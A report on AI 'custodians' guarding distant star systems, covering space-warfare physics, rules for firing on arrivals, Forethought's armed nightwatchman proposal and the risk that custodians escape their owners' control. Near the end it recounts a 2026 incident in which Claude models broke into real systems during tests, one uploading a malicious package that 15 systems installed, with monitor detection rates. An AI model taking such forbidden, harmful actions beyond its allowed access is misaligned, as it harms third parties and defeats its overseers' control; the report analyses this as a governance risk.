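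Projectiles can correct their aim in flight with their own sensors and thrusters. But they travel slower than light, so a defender has time to react. Space is so empty that a small sideways push is enough to make a projectile miss if it can't steer back. The defender can push it with a laser, which takes far less energy than launching the projectile did.

Invasion ships have the worst prospects. They must brake as they approach the system, which takes fuel and points a bright exhaust at the defenders. They must then fight with only what they brought against defenders who have an established industry.

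A careful defender would scatter into billions of mobile habitats, each carrying hydrogen for its own fusion reactor. It would post telescopes far outside its galaxy, spread dust along the likely approaches, hide weapons for retaliation, and hunt down any self-replicating probes that got in. Wiblin quotes Millidge, who compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". He concludes that defenders have a strong advantage "so long as they prepare ahead of time", and that galaxies will mostly stay with whoever settled them first. An attacker who wanted resources would lose more than it gained, though one who valued destruction for its own sake might still start a war.

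This is encouraging for galaxies, but a custodian in its first few centuries may be alone, and its most likely enemy is from the same species and a few light-years away. Even the argument's author expects a much closer balance between neighbouring solar systems. Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, objects that assuming two equal sides makes the result circular. That is a little harsh, since an attacker can lose to an equal, but the assumption does rule out the attacker's simplest way to win, which is to have far more industry than the defender.

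### How warning time shrinks

Warning time is the interval between seeing an attacker's launch and its arrival. Suppose an attacker launches a projectile from d light-years away at a fraction β of the speed of light. The projectile arrives after d/β years and the light from its launch after d years, so the defender has

warning time = d/β − d = d(1/β − 1)

A defender would have about 278,000 years of warning before a projectile arrived from 2.5 million light-years away at 90% of light speed. When the defender sees the launch, the projectile still has 250,000 light-years to travel, which takes about 278,000 years at that speed. Wiblin gives "up to 250,000 years", which is the remaining distance in light-years rather than the travel time.

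| Projectile's speed | From 10 light-years | From 1,000 light-years | From 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 90 years | 9,000 years | 22.5 million years |
| 50% | 10 years | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 111 years | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 37 days | 10 years | 25,000 years |

(All figures in the table are the author's own, from the formula.)

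At still higher speeds, defenders would get almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers vessels so fast that time on board runs about 10,000 times slower than outside. Such a vessel flying towards Earth would see the whole history of our civilisation, about 10,000 years, in less than a year. People on Earth would see the vessel's approach compressed even more. If it left from 10 light-years away, the light from its departure would arrive about 1.6 seconds before it did (author's calculation). According to *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015), collisions with interstellar matter may make such speeds impossible, which would help defenders.

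All these warning times assume that the defender notices the launch. A rival with a busy industry could probably hide a launch among its other activities. If the defender misses it, the warning starts when a telescope detects the projectile, and d in the formula becomes the projectile's distance at that moment.

That distance could be very short. Gas and sunlight heat a fast object, and *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates how close one would have to come before the James Webb Space Telescope could detect its glow. The table also gives the warning time at each distance, calculated for this report. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

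| Distance at detection | Smallest visible object | Warning at 10% of light speed | Warning at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AU | About 400 metres | 5 days | 92 minutes |
| 10 AU | 100 metres | 12 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 AU | Half a metre | 75 minutes | 55 seconds |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because an object at 90% of light speed would get hotter and be easier to see than the slower ones Hoang and Loeb considered. But the sensitivity they assume requires an exposure of nearly three hours. At a tenth of light speed, a half-metre projectile first visible at 1 AU would strike before the exposure was half finished. The telescope also has to be pointing in the right direction.

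*MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations, reached a similar result for a large, unstealthy probe coming straight at Earth at 12% of light speed. Korhonen says a telescope like Hubble might see it at 10 to 20 AU, 12 to 24 hours before it arrives. But the probe keeps moving while its light travels to the telescope, so the warning would be about 10 to 20 hours. An object on a collision course also hardly moves against the background stars, so it is easy to mistake for one. Korhonen concludes that reliable detection and defence would need "significant off-planet infrastructure".

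### Pushing a projectile aside

A projectile needs very little mass to cause a devastating impact. Korhonen calculates that one tonne at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.33 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield he cites for all the world's nuclear weapons. A custodian therefore has to stop nearly everything aimed at its important equipment.

The energy costs do favour the defender. Take a one-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed, which carries 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. To make it miss a planet-sized target, the defender has to shift it about 10,000 kilometres sideways. With a day to go, this takes a sideways speed of 116 metres per second. If the defender provides all of it by bouncing laser light off the projectile's side, the energy needed is

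γ × mass × sideways speed × c ÷ 2 ≈ 4 × 10¹³ joules

where γ, which is 2.3 at this speed, accounts for relativity. The launch took about three million times as much energy as the deflection. Boiling material off the projectile's surface would push it even more cheaply. With only 100 seconds to go, the advantage falls to about 3,000 (author's calculation, ignoring light that misses).

A working projectile could use a small thruster to cancel a push of 116 metres per second, so the defender also has to disable its sensors or engine. A later push is harder to cancel, but it is also harder to deliver.

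Even this low-energy defence is far beyond a dormant seed. A seed with a one-kilowatt reactor would need almost 1,300 years to generate 4 × 10¹³ joules. The pilot plant described earlier, which produces 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, could generate that much energy in a third of a millisecond.

A pilot plant could still lose to a rival with much more industry. If the rival used the full output of a heavy swarm, 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, to launch such projectiles, it could send 1.1 million every second. The plant could deflect about 3,250 a second if it aimed perfectly and wasted no energy. Deflecting a projectile takes only about a three-millionth of the energy needed to launch it, but the rival has a billion times as much power (author's calculation).

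To have a day to respond, the custodian also has to detect a projectile moving at 90% of light speed when it is still about 1,600 AU away, 16 times as far as the most distant case in the table above. The custodian could post telescopes that far out in every direction. If each could spot a projectile passing within 10 AU, covering the whole sphere would take about 100,000 of them (author's calculation).

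*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a draft posted online, argues that an AI defending Earth from the ground could not stop an attack by a hostile AI that had escaped into space and used the resources there. The hostile AI could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steer a large meteorite at us.

### Lasers from a neighbouring star

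A laser beam spreads as it travels, which limits what it can do from another galaxy. For a mirror of width D sending light of wavelength λ over a distance L, the radius of the central spot is

r = 1.22 λL ÷ D

A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide focuses green light (500 nanometres) to a spot with a radius of about 58 kilometres from 10 light-years away, 5,800 kilometres from 1,000 light-years, and 14 million kilometres from Andromeda (author's calculation).

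An attacker in Andromeda would therefore need a mirror about 2.3 million kilometres wide to narrow the beam to the size of Earth. Space-Warfare-Analysis raises the same objection, but its estimate of the required width, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, is thousands of times too large for the spot it discusses. With a mirror only 1,000 kilometres wide, about one part in five million of the light would hit Earth. A 10³⁵-watt beam would still destroy the planet in about an hour and a half (author's calculation), so spreading would not protect a planet from an entire galaxy's lasers.

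An attacker needs much less power among neighbouring stars. A rival 10 light-years away with only a pilot plant could send half the plant's output through a 1,000-kilometre mirror. The beam would light a 58-kilometre spot at about 4,500 times the strength of sunlight at Earth, enough to melt the surface of an asteroid.

The rival would have to predict the target's position, because it sees the target as it was 10 years ago and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. Changing the target's speed by a tenth of a millimetre per second would move it out of the beam's spot in that time (author's calculation, ignoring the curve of its orbit). A seed on a small asteroid could do this by throwing off a small amount of rock. The light-speed delay therefore protects small, mobile things even from neighbours, as long as they keep changing course and the rival can't light up the whole region.

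A swarm of collectors can't dodge a laser attack because it has to stay around its star. If the rival 10 light-years away has a full swarm of its own and can turn all its power into laser light, it could spread the beam over a circle with a radius of 2 million kilometres and still heat thin foil to about 3,000 K. Aluminium melts at about 930 K. Covering a swarm the size of Mercury's orbit would take about 800 one-second shots, or a quarter of an hour (author's calculation). The foil on the far side would survive until the near side was gone. Thicker collectors would last longer, but not by enough to change the outcome.

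Moving the energy supply away from the star, as Millidge's defender does, is not practical for a custodian. Even at the faster rate of gas removal considered earlier, removing all the gas from a Sun-like star would take 10 billion years (author's calculation). Dismantling the star would also destroy much of what the custodian was holding in trust.

Attacks from inside the system are harder still to guard against. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) points out that in peacetime everyone can observe the orbits of everyone else's habitats, so a secret strike on all of them at once could be "devastating and total". It also predicts that a group scattered through the outer reaches of a system would have an enormous advantage over an enemy near the star, because the enemy would have much more space to search. Collectors are near the star, so an intruder who settled quietly among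 the comets would have this advantage.

Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, spacecraft mobility and the tracking of objects are giving attackers a similar advantage near Earth today. Defenders there, however, don't have interstellar distances to protect them. Goodman recommends defensive technology and tactics, and more information sharing.

### Small invaders are hard to see

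To take the system after destroying a swarm, the rival still has to send something that can land and build, and that craft has to brake. In the galactic war, ships braking for thousands of years would be an obvious target. Ships that brake without a rocket could also be detected. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) includes the radiation that magnetic sails give off and the strongly shifted light that light sails reflect among the ways to detect fast craft.

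A lone seed would be much harder to spot than a fleet. Suppose the rival sends a one-tonne seed that brakes with a fusion rocket at a hundredth of Earth's gravity. Near the end of the journey, its exhaust carries about 1.4 billion watts. Even if all of that power became light visible to Webb, a telescope as sensitive as Webb would detect it only within about 300 AU, roughly a year before landing (author's estimate). In practice, most of the energy would stay in the exhaust's motion, and the telescope would have to be pointed in the right direction.

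A year is more than enough time for a custodian with a pilot plant. Using half its power and a mirror one kilometre wide, the plant could heat the approaching seed to more than 3,000 K while it was still 300 AU away (author's calculation). Defence is dominant against a single small arrival, if the custodian's rules allow it to fire.

### The case for striking first

The essayist Gwern reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge in *Colder Wars*, which argues that space warfare rewards whoever strikes first. Early in the Cold War, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Gwern lists four features of nuclear war that made this tempting:

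- An attacker could strike everywhere at once.
- Each strike was devastating.
- No defence could stop the missiles.
- The victim might see them too late to respond.

Gwern thinks all four apply even more strongly in space. An attacker can approach from any direction, since space has no chokepoints to guard, and can use asteroids or small moons as weapons. If a defender blew up a billion tons of ice heading for New York at half the speed of light, the fragments would keep heading for the city.

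The Cold War stayed cold partly because each side knew whom to retaliate against. Gwern doubts that the victim of an interstellar attack would know this. If the attacker used a rock from the victim's own outer belt, examining it would show only that it was local. An attacker could even steal a rock from one system and throw it at another, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong people.

The ice example holds for a planet like Earth but is weaker for a small target. If the defender broke up the ice a year before impact and the pieces flew apart at 100 metres per second, only about four parts in a million would hit Earth. Those 4,000 tonnes would still carry about 2,000 times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons, by Korhonen's figures. An asteroid 10 kilometres across would be hit by about 2.5 kilograms on average (author's calculation). Gwern is mostly concerned with populated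 planets, and a custodian has little reason to be based on one.

The moons can be ignored because accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take more than 20,000 years of the Sun's entire energy output (author's calculation).

Gwern also thinks defenders would have considerable advantages. Telescopes could spot approaching spaceships from far away, and defenders could bury weapons on a planet and use its oceans to absorb heat. A network of telescopes with a huge laser would beat any remotely plausible fleet. But an asteroid could carry lasers too, and it would only have to hold out until impact. Gwern admits it "is not clear" which side would win, then assumes the attacker would because he isn't optimistic. The essay's strongest claim, that there is no point in trying to defend, therefore depends on a question it leaves open.

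Korhonen thinks striking first would be a gamble even for a powerful attacker. To avoid being punished, it must identify the right targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no dangerous witnesses. If it is 95% sure of each, and the four are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90% each, the chance is 34%. Korhonen considers even 18.5% enough to make an attacker cautious.

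This reasoning gives a dormant seed much less protection. The seed can't retaliate, so the attacker only has to worry about witnesses. If the attacker is 95% sure that there are no witnesses who matter, its risk falls from 18.5% to 5% (author's calculation). The seed's own report could create a witness, but only once the report arrived.

Witnesses are also central to *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a mathematical study of whether to strike a neighbour, cooperate with it or do neither. Of the 16 earlier treatments Dam examined, 10 assume that everyone involved is known. In one of Dam's examples, an agent faces a neighbour that is certain to attack it repeatedly. Over three time steps, the agent survives an expected 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor cooperates. Striking is therefore better by 0.72 steps if nobody else is there.

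But an unseen third party might attack agents that strike and help those that don't. In the worst case, striking then leaves the agent 0.9 steps worse off than holding back. Striking is sure to be the better bet, whatever else the agent believes about third parties, only if the chance that one acts is at most 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5%. Above that, holding back is better under some beliefs about who is out there. Over 201 steps instead of three, the limit drops to 3.9%, because a third party has much longer to help or harm. Dam doesn't recommend restraint, and the arguments for holding back also have limits. But an attacker who expects to live with the consequences for thousands of years can't justify a first strike by studying only its victim, because third parties may respond.

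### How much industry defence requires

Millidge and Gwern disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect anything large on a predictable path to be very vulnerable. Millidge's defender survives because it doesn't depend on any such target, while Gwern's depends on its home planet. A custodian can choose to be like Millidge's defender. Its collectors will always be exposed, but it can keep spare factories, sensors and copies of its instructions on small bodies whose orbits it keeps changing.

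A rival's lasers can wreck a swarm of foil collectors, but the star and nearly all the rock in the system would remain, and the claimants could replace the swarm in a few decades, as the Mercury model showed. They would suffer a lasting loss only if the rival then moved in and kept the survivors from rebuilding. The custodian's main task is therefore to keep some industry working until the invaders arrive. To take the system, an attacker has to either find every hidden factory from light-years away, using old information, or send enough force to deal with whatever it missed.

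This kind of defence takes a lot of building, though far less than a full swarm. The custodian needs enough power to stop small arrivals, distant telescopes to see them coming, and spares it can bring back into use after a strike. A pilot plant could power all of this. The plant couldn't protect itself from a nearby rival with a full swarm, but matching that rival would mean enclosing the star, and even then the two swarms could destroy each other. Distance and hidden spares help more against such a rival than extra collectors do.

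A custodian that stays dormant has none of these advantages, and defence dominance could even work against it. In the simplified Mercury model, an intruder who lands unnoticed needs about 15 years to build its own pilot plant. After that, the intruder has the power, the telescopes and the hidden spares, and anyone the claimants send to remove it has to brake in front of its lasers.

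## Arming the custodian

A custodian with a pilot plant could destroy a small craft months before it landed, but nobody seems to have written rules for when it should. The custodian would have to apply any such rules alone, because Earth is too far away to consult.

Armed forces near Earth haven't settled the matter either. American doctrine allows active defence against "imminent" threats to friendly satellites but does not define "imminent", as Townsend (2020) points out in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*. A hostile state's satellite might count as an imminent threat because it shares an orbit with a friendly one, or only once it comes within a certain distance. Commanders can argue about this case by case, but a custodian needs a definition before it leaves.

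### A ship that nobody announced

To spot rival expansion, the custodian has to decide what counts as settling a system. Conduct is a better test than motives, which the custodian can't observe, or equipment, since any crew that hopes to survive will bring a factory. An arrival counts as a rival once it mines more than a set amount, copies itself, launches probes or refuses inspection. The custodian would usually have time to notice, because an intruder in the simplified Mercury model needs about 15 years to build a pilot plant.

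Rightful owners should be fairly easy to recognise, because news of their ownership travels at light speed and arrives before they do. Anyone who claims ownership but arrives unannounced is therefore suspicious, though a failure of Earth's transmitter might explain the missing announcement.

Refugees are a much harder case. Suppose a 10,000-tonne ship approaches from a settlement ten light-years away, slowing from a tenth of light speed at a hundredth of Earth's gravity. (The figures for this ship are the author's own.) It starts braking half a light-year out, almost ten years before it arrives, and the custodian might be able to see its exhaust from that distance. The custodian hails the ship and learns ten months later that it carries 1,000 people who are fleeing a war and whom no order from Earth mentions.

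If the custodian turns an arriving ship away in its first message, the ship can save its remaining fuel, coast on at 9% of light speed and reach a star five light-years farther on in about 55 years. If the custodian waits until a year before the landing, the ship will have slowed to 1% of light speed and the same trip will take 500 years. Either way, the ship needs a suitable star almost straight ahead. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that a seed which fails at its chosen star is too weak to try another. If that is true of this ship, those aboard will die if they obey an order to leave.

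Shooting out a ship's engines a year before landing would also kill anyone aboard, because the ship would cross the system at 3,000 kilometres a second and never stop. Once the ship has parked, the custodian can disable it without killing anyone, so the humane course is to let it stop in a distant orbit and inspect it there.

People lose least by heeding a warning if it reaches them before they leave home. A beacon switched on when the custodian arrives takes ten years to reach this settlement, and a ship from there takes 100 years to make the trip. Anyone who arrives from there in the first 110 years may therefore have set out in good faith.

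The table shows what the custodian risks with each choice.

| Who is aboard | Let them settle | Hold them in a distant orbit | Destroy the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | No harm | They wait for their own property | The custodian kills the people it works for |
| Refugees | They use some rock and power | They live under guard | 1,000 innocent people die |
| Rivals | They could have a pilot plant in 15 years | The custodian must guard them indefinitely | The system stays in trust |

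The custodian should use lethal force only when waiting any longer would leave it unable to stop an attack. Until then, it can hold its fire without losing the system, because it can still shoot later. A custodian that only counted expected lives would fire almost at once. If an average star can support 10 billion people, as in Bostrom's lower estimate, the system could hold ten million times as many people as the ship, so a one-in-ten-million chance of losing the system would seem to justify killing everyone aboard. This is a bad argument mainly because it leaves out the option to wait, but also because a successful rival might fill the system with people too.

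How long a custodian can wait before responding to a stranger depends on how much harm it can absorb. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right, which Britain rejected, to interfere in other countries' affairs. A custodian with distant telescopes and hidden spare factories can wait as Britain did, but one that would lose everything in a single strike has to treat every stranger as an enemy.

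At 10 kilowatts each, the refugees need less than a ten-billionth of the pilot plant's output, so the custodian could hold them by beaming them power and keeping their factory sealed. The main danger is that the ship drops off small seeds on its way in. The standing orders could allow the custodian to destroy any uncrewed object that leaves the ship without permission. They should also guarantee the refugees' power supply, since people who depend on an armed custodian for electricity can't otherwise dispute its decisions.

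### Forethought's nightwatchman

In the most developed proposal for an armed AI guard, from Forethought, the guard travels with the settlers so that it doesn't have to identify strangers at the destination. Forethought named it after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The AI 2040 supplement had briefly mentioned a similar guard as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others.

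Forethought wants such a guard because one rogue star system could harm all the others even if nobody could conquer them. It might burn up resources in a race to expand, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also destroy everything within reach by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

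Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, with these powers and duties:

- It keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony, which may mean monitoring heavy industry and any new superintelligence.
- It stops probes from leaving unless they carry a copy of it and obey rules against wasteful racing.
- It prevents a short list of prohibited acts, and probably has to audit how people use computers and other resources to do so.
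- It enforces contracts between star systems if the parties ask it to.
- It might collect taxes and spend them on public goods.
- It accepts updates from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone has voted for or a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

Forethought wants the guards to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. If the Milky Way has 250 billion stars and each gets a colony, the chance of failure at each colony must be well under one in 250 billion (author's calculation). Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today but thinks it might become possible with backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to meet its specification).

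The most basic objection Forethought raises to its own plan is that the guards would cause lock-in. Their code could end moral progress if it covers too much and is too hard to change, but rogue groups will find loopholes or rewrite it if it covers too little or is too easy to change. Forethought replies that its plan may come close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives include one AI making every important decision.

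Identical guards could also share a flaw, which would be disastrous because they would have the military advantage everywhere. Varying the design helps, but each added design increases the chance that at least one is bad. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every guard fails. With ten independent designs, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the systems (author's calculation). Using several designs is a good choice for custodians, because a failure in one empty system mostly stays there. It could be a terrible choice for the nightwatchman, because a single unguarded colony might be able to destroy all the others.

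The plan also requires a lot of surveillance, possibly of every large industrial facility in every colony. Some people would find the future less worth having as a result. Forethought would limit enforcement to the gravest harms and suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has cut the galaxies off from one another. That separation would confine a disaster to one galaxy but would not prevent suffering there.

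The paper's support for a nightwatchman is conditional. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code, the paper says, "we would probably oppose it". An armed custodian should meet the same condition, although its job is simpler because an empty system has no citizens to watch and no contracts to enforce. But the custodian has to judge strangers, whereas a nightwatchman knows its settlers from the day they leave.

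### Guarding the launch site or the destination

Stopping a ship before launch is much easier than dealing with it when it arrives. Before launch, inspectors can board it, question the crew and ask a court to decide, and if they are wrong, the travellers lose some time. While everyone still lives around the Sun, one inspectorate could also protect every star within 1,000 light-years. Guarding the stars themselves would take an armed custodian at each one, or at least ten million in all.

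However, launches get easier to hide as industry grows. A full swarm of heavy collectors around the Sun would take about 14 billionths of a second to produce the energy that the four-tonne seed described earlier carries at launch (author's calculation), so nobody would notice that energy missing. The launcher might still reveal the plan, since a coilgun for this seed would be three times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

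A single self-replicating probe whose launch was missed could settle a system and send out more. Forethought therefore wants guards in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race or threaten other systems, and warns that guards sent later might be outrun or overpowered. It would exempt slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves. Custodians at the destination are a useful second line of defence against missed launches, people who left before the rules existed, and other civilisations.

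The trouble with guarding the launch site is that it puts the force where the people are. An armed guard for the solar system would need the power to overrule every government in it, while a custodian 1,000 light-years away mostly threatens those who approach. While launchers are still few and enormous, unarmed inspectors backed by a treaty might be enough, and they would be much easier to remove than an armed guard.

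### Why neighbours would fear a defensive weapon

Whoever arms a custodian will say that the weapons are for defence, and other groups will have trouble checking. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off any other country's trade and colonies. Before the First World War, Britain saw Germany's new fleet as a threat and often overlooked that the Germans had the same reason to fear the British navy.

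Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack is stronger and the arms look alike. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and everyone has a reason to strike first. If defence is stronger and its weapons are recognisable, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone.

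Beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage matter as much as the facts. Townsend argues that officials overestimate how strongly space near Earth favours attackers. A single satellite is easy to destroy, but denying a country all use of space is much harder when the work can be spread across thousands of satellites. States that ignore this may start an avoidable arms race. Similarly, an advantage for defenders would do little to calm rival groups around other stars unless they believed it existed.

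Jervis describes a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep enemies out but cannot enter their territory. Fixed fortifications come closest to this, and a custodian's laser could come fairly close if its mirror were small. With half the pilot plant's output and a one-kilometre mirror, the laser can destroy a small seed 300 AU away. Ten light-years away, the same beam spreads over a circle 58,000 kilometres in radius and is about 1/200 as intense as sunlight at Earth.

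A launch laser is much more threatening. To push a sail to a tenth of light speed at a hundredth of Earth's gravity, its beam has to stay focused across half a light-year. To keep the beam as narrow at that distance as the small mirror keeps it at 300 AU, the laser needs a mirror about 100 times as wide. With the same power, that beam would be about 45 times as intense as sunlight at Earth when it reached a neighbour ten light-years away (author's calculation). Slowing the owners' ships doesn't require such a large mirror. A one-kilometre mirror could stop the 100,000-tonne ship described earlier if the ship carried a sail about 130 kilometres across (author's calculation).

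Neighbours might therefore tolerate a custodian that can receive ships but not launch them. They would find it hard to check that it can't launch ships, because many small mirrors working in step can focus light like a single large one. Spare factories hidden on asteroids are more reassuring, since they help a custodian survive an attack but can't hurt anyone at a distance.

Satellites already cause suspicions of this kind. In 2014 Russia launched three military communications satellites, and an undeclared object that had looked like launch debris began to manoeuvre. Townsend reports guesses ranging from an experimental repair craft to a satellite killer. In 2018 Chinese researchers proposed an orbiting laser that would heat debris until it fell out of orbit. The laser could presumably damage working satellites too. Townsend suggests counting repair craft, because a state that launches far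 more of them than it has satellites to repair is probably planning something else. A custody agreement could use the same test by specifying how much power and how many mirrors a system of a given size needs.

Even honest defenders tend to expand. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. A custodian that wanted more warning time could use the same reasoning to justify placing sentries around the neighbouring stars, and then guards to protect the sentries.

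### Whether arms would prevent a race or start one

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is the classic account of how a race to the stars might waste resources. It models settlers who land at a star, build up resources and launch seeds towards the next one. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. If enough generations pass and settlers' values vary, those who devote the most resources to speed come to dominate the frontier.

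Colonies at the front put almost all their resources into the race. If only one seed in a million survives the trip, a colony there has resources for only about a million seeds and ends up with a single successor. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Even the settlers left behind would want to leave and catch up, so few would build anything lasting.

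Sandberg doubts that the waste would be so large. Probes that jump straight to distant galaxies go through few generations, so competition has less time to select the most wasteful settlers. He also calculates that reaching the highest practical speeds would take a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. But rivals already at top speed might keep launching extra probes for the small chance that one wins, and he warns that bad ground rules could cause major waste once settlers are too far apart to coordinate. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

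If everyone trusts armed custodians to hand systems over fairly, landing first in Hanson's race gains nothing. Without that trust, the weapons make Hanson's assumption true, because whoever lands first can keep the place. Every suspicious group then has a reason to get there before the custodian does.

They would have plenty of time to try. On the 10,000-year trip described earlier, a rival with probes 10% faster could leave 900 years after an armed fleet and still arrive first. In Sandberg's analysis, if both sides can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places faster. The weaker side's best chance is to launch early and in secret. If the strongest bloc openly armed its custodians, it could provoke the early, secret launches that inspectors are least likely to catch.

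People would probably read a joint fleet differently. Jervis notes that single dominant powers, such as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, have waged most major campaigns of expansion, while coalitions of rough equals have usually defended the status quo. Allies planning a conquest have to worry about how to divide the gains, and few alliances survive that for long. A fleet that needs the consent of several mutually suspicious governments to fire is unlikely to seize a star for any of them.

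That reassurance depends on who controls the weapons. If each government arms its own ships under a common flag, the coalition could break up on the way and leave several hostile fleets. Jervis points out that three coalitions against Napoleon dissolved before he was defeated. A coalition also does little to reassure those outside it, who may expect the members to divide the stars among themselves. Reserving shares for outsiders and giving them a say over the use of force would make the coalition look less like a cartel.

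A bloc that sent weapons to other stars on its own would be asked why it needed them. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more weapons when it was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully. With nobody living around those stars, the bloc would find that question even harder to answer, especially if it was already the strongest.

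The bloc could reassure others by letting them take the probes apart before launch, since nobody could do so afterwards. Inspecting only the outside would not be enough because, as Townsend says of military satellites, a craft can look right for its stated purpose and still have weapons inside. The bloc could also send custodians without weapons and arm them later if a rival appeared. That would calm a race more than sending lasers from the start, but it would not remove the worry completely, because a factory that can make mirrors for collecting starlight can also make them for a weapon.

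## How a custodian's capability becomes its own power

A custodian could also use that factory against the claimants. The power, sensors and weapons needed to keep rivals out are enough to keep the owners out too. Whoever controls the equipment when the owners ask for their property decides whether they get it. That could be the senders, the probe's AI, a distant copy of that AI, or a thief.

### Who could end up in control

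The senders can take the system most easily, by doing nothing. The probe waits for a release message it can authenticate, so whoever holds the signing key can keep the system by never sending one. If ownership takes two centuries to settle, the key will pass to people nobody chose for the job. A default release date would limit this stalling only if the senders had not kept a private way to change it.

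The AI could go beyond its orders without any ambitions of its own. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Anthropic found no concealment and no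 goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulated replay, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. A custodian that misread its evidence in the same way could decide that an order didn't apply, with nobody within light-years to correct it.

Copying adds a further risk, because small differences build up. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some settlement will go badly wrong as billions of them slowly diverge from their parent civilisations, and custodians that copy themselves could diverge too. Suppose one copy in a million has an altered remit that goes unnoticed, and it passes the change on to its own copies. After 37 doublings, enough to reach every star in the galaxy, about 2.5 million of the 137 billion probes would have an altered remit (author's calculation). Most changes would probably do little or stop the probe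 working, but probes that lost their limit on copying would spread faster than the originals.

Good error correction can make copying mistakes extremely rare. Drift is more dangerous in custodians that learn from experience and teach their copies the lessons, because a checksum can't detect a bad lesson that was copied correctly. A dormant seed makes no copies, though its goals could still change over thousands of years.

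An outsider could capture one probe by boarding it, or all of them by stealing the signing key. Probes that the senders have equipped to do more would give the outsider more power. Suppose a thief sends every custodian a forged order, and people on Earth discover the theft ten years later. Their correction reaches each star ten years after the forgery, however far away the star is. That might be soon enough if the custodian has only just unlocked its factory, but a competent thief would first order the custodians to accept no further messages.

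### What the orders leave out

A custody agreement can forbid all of this, but it cannot provide for everything that might happen in a thousand years. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) examines who decides what a contract doesn't cover. It separates specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights, and they make almost no distinction between owning something and being able to control it.

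With no court nearby to enforce anyone's title, the custodian of a distant star holds the residual rights, which means it decides whatever its orders don't cover. They might not cover the discovery of microbes in a local ocean, or a merger between two of the governments that signed the agreement. At 1,000 light-years, the custodian's decision will stand for at least 2,000 years before it can receive a reply.

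Senders who keep an emergency override create a similar problem. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot commit to intervening selectively, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance. The senders may sincerely promise to use the override only in a real emergency, but if they could list the emergencies, they could cover them in the standing orders and wouldn't need an override.

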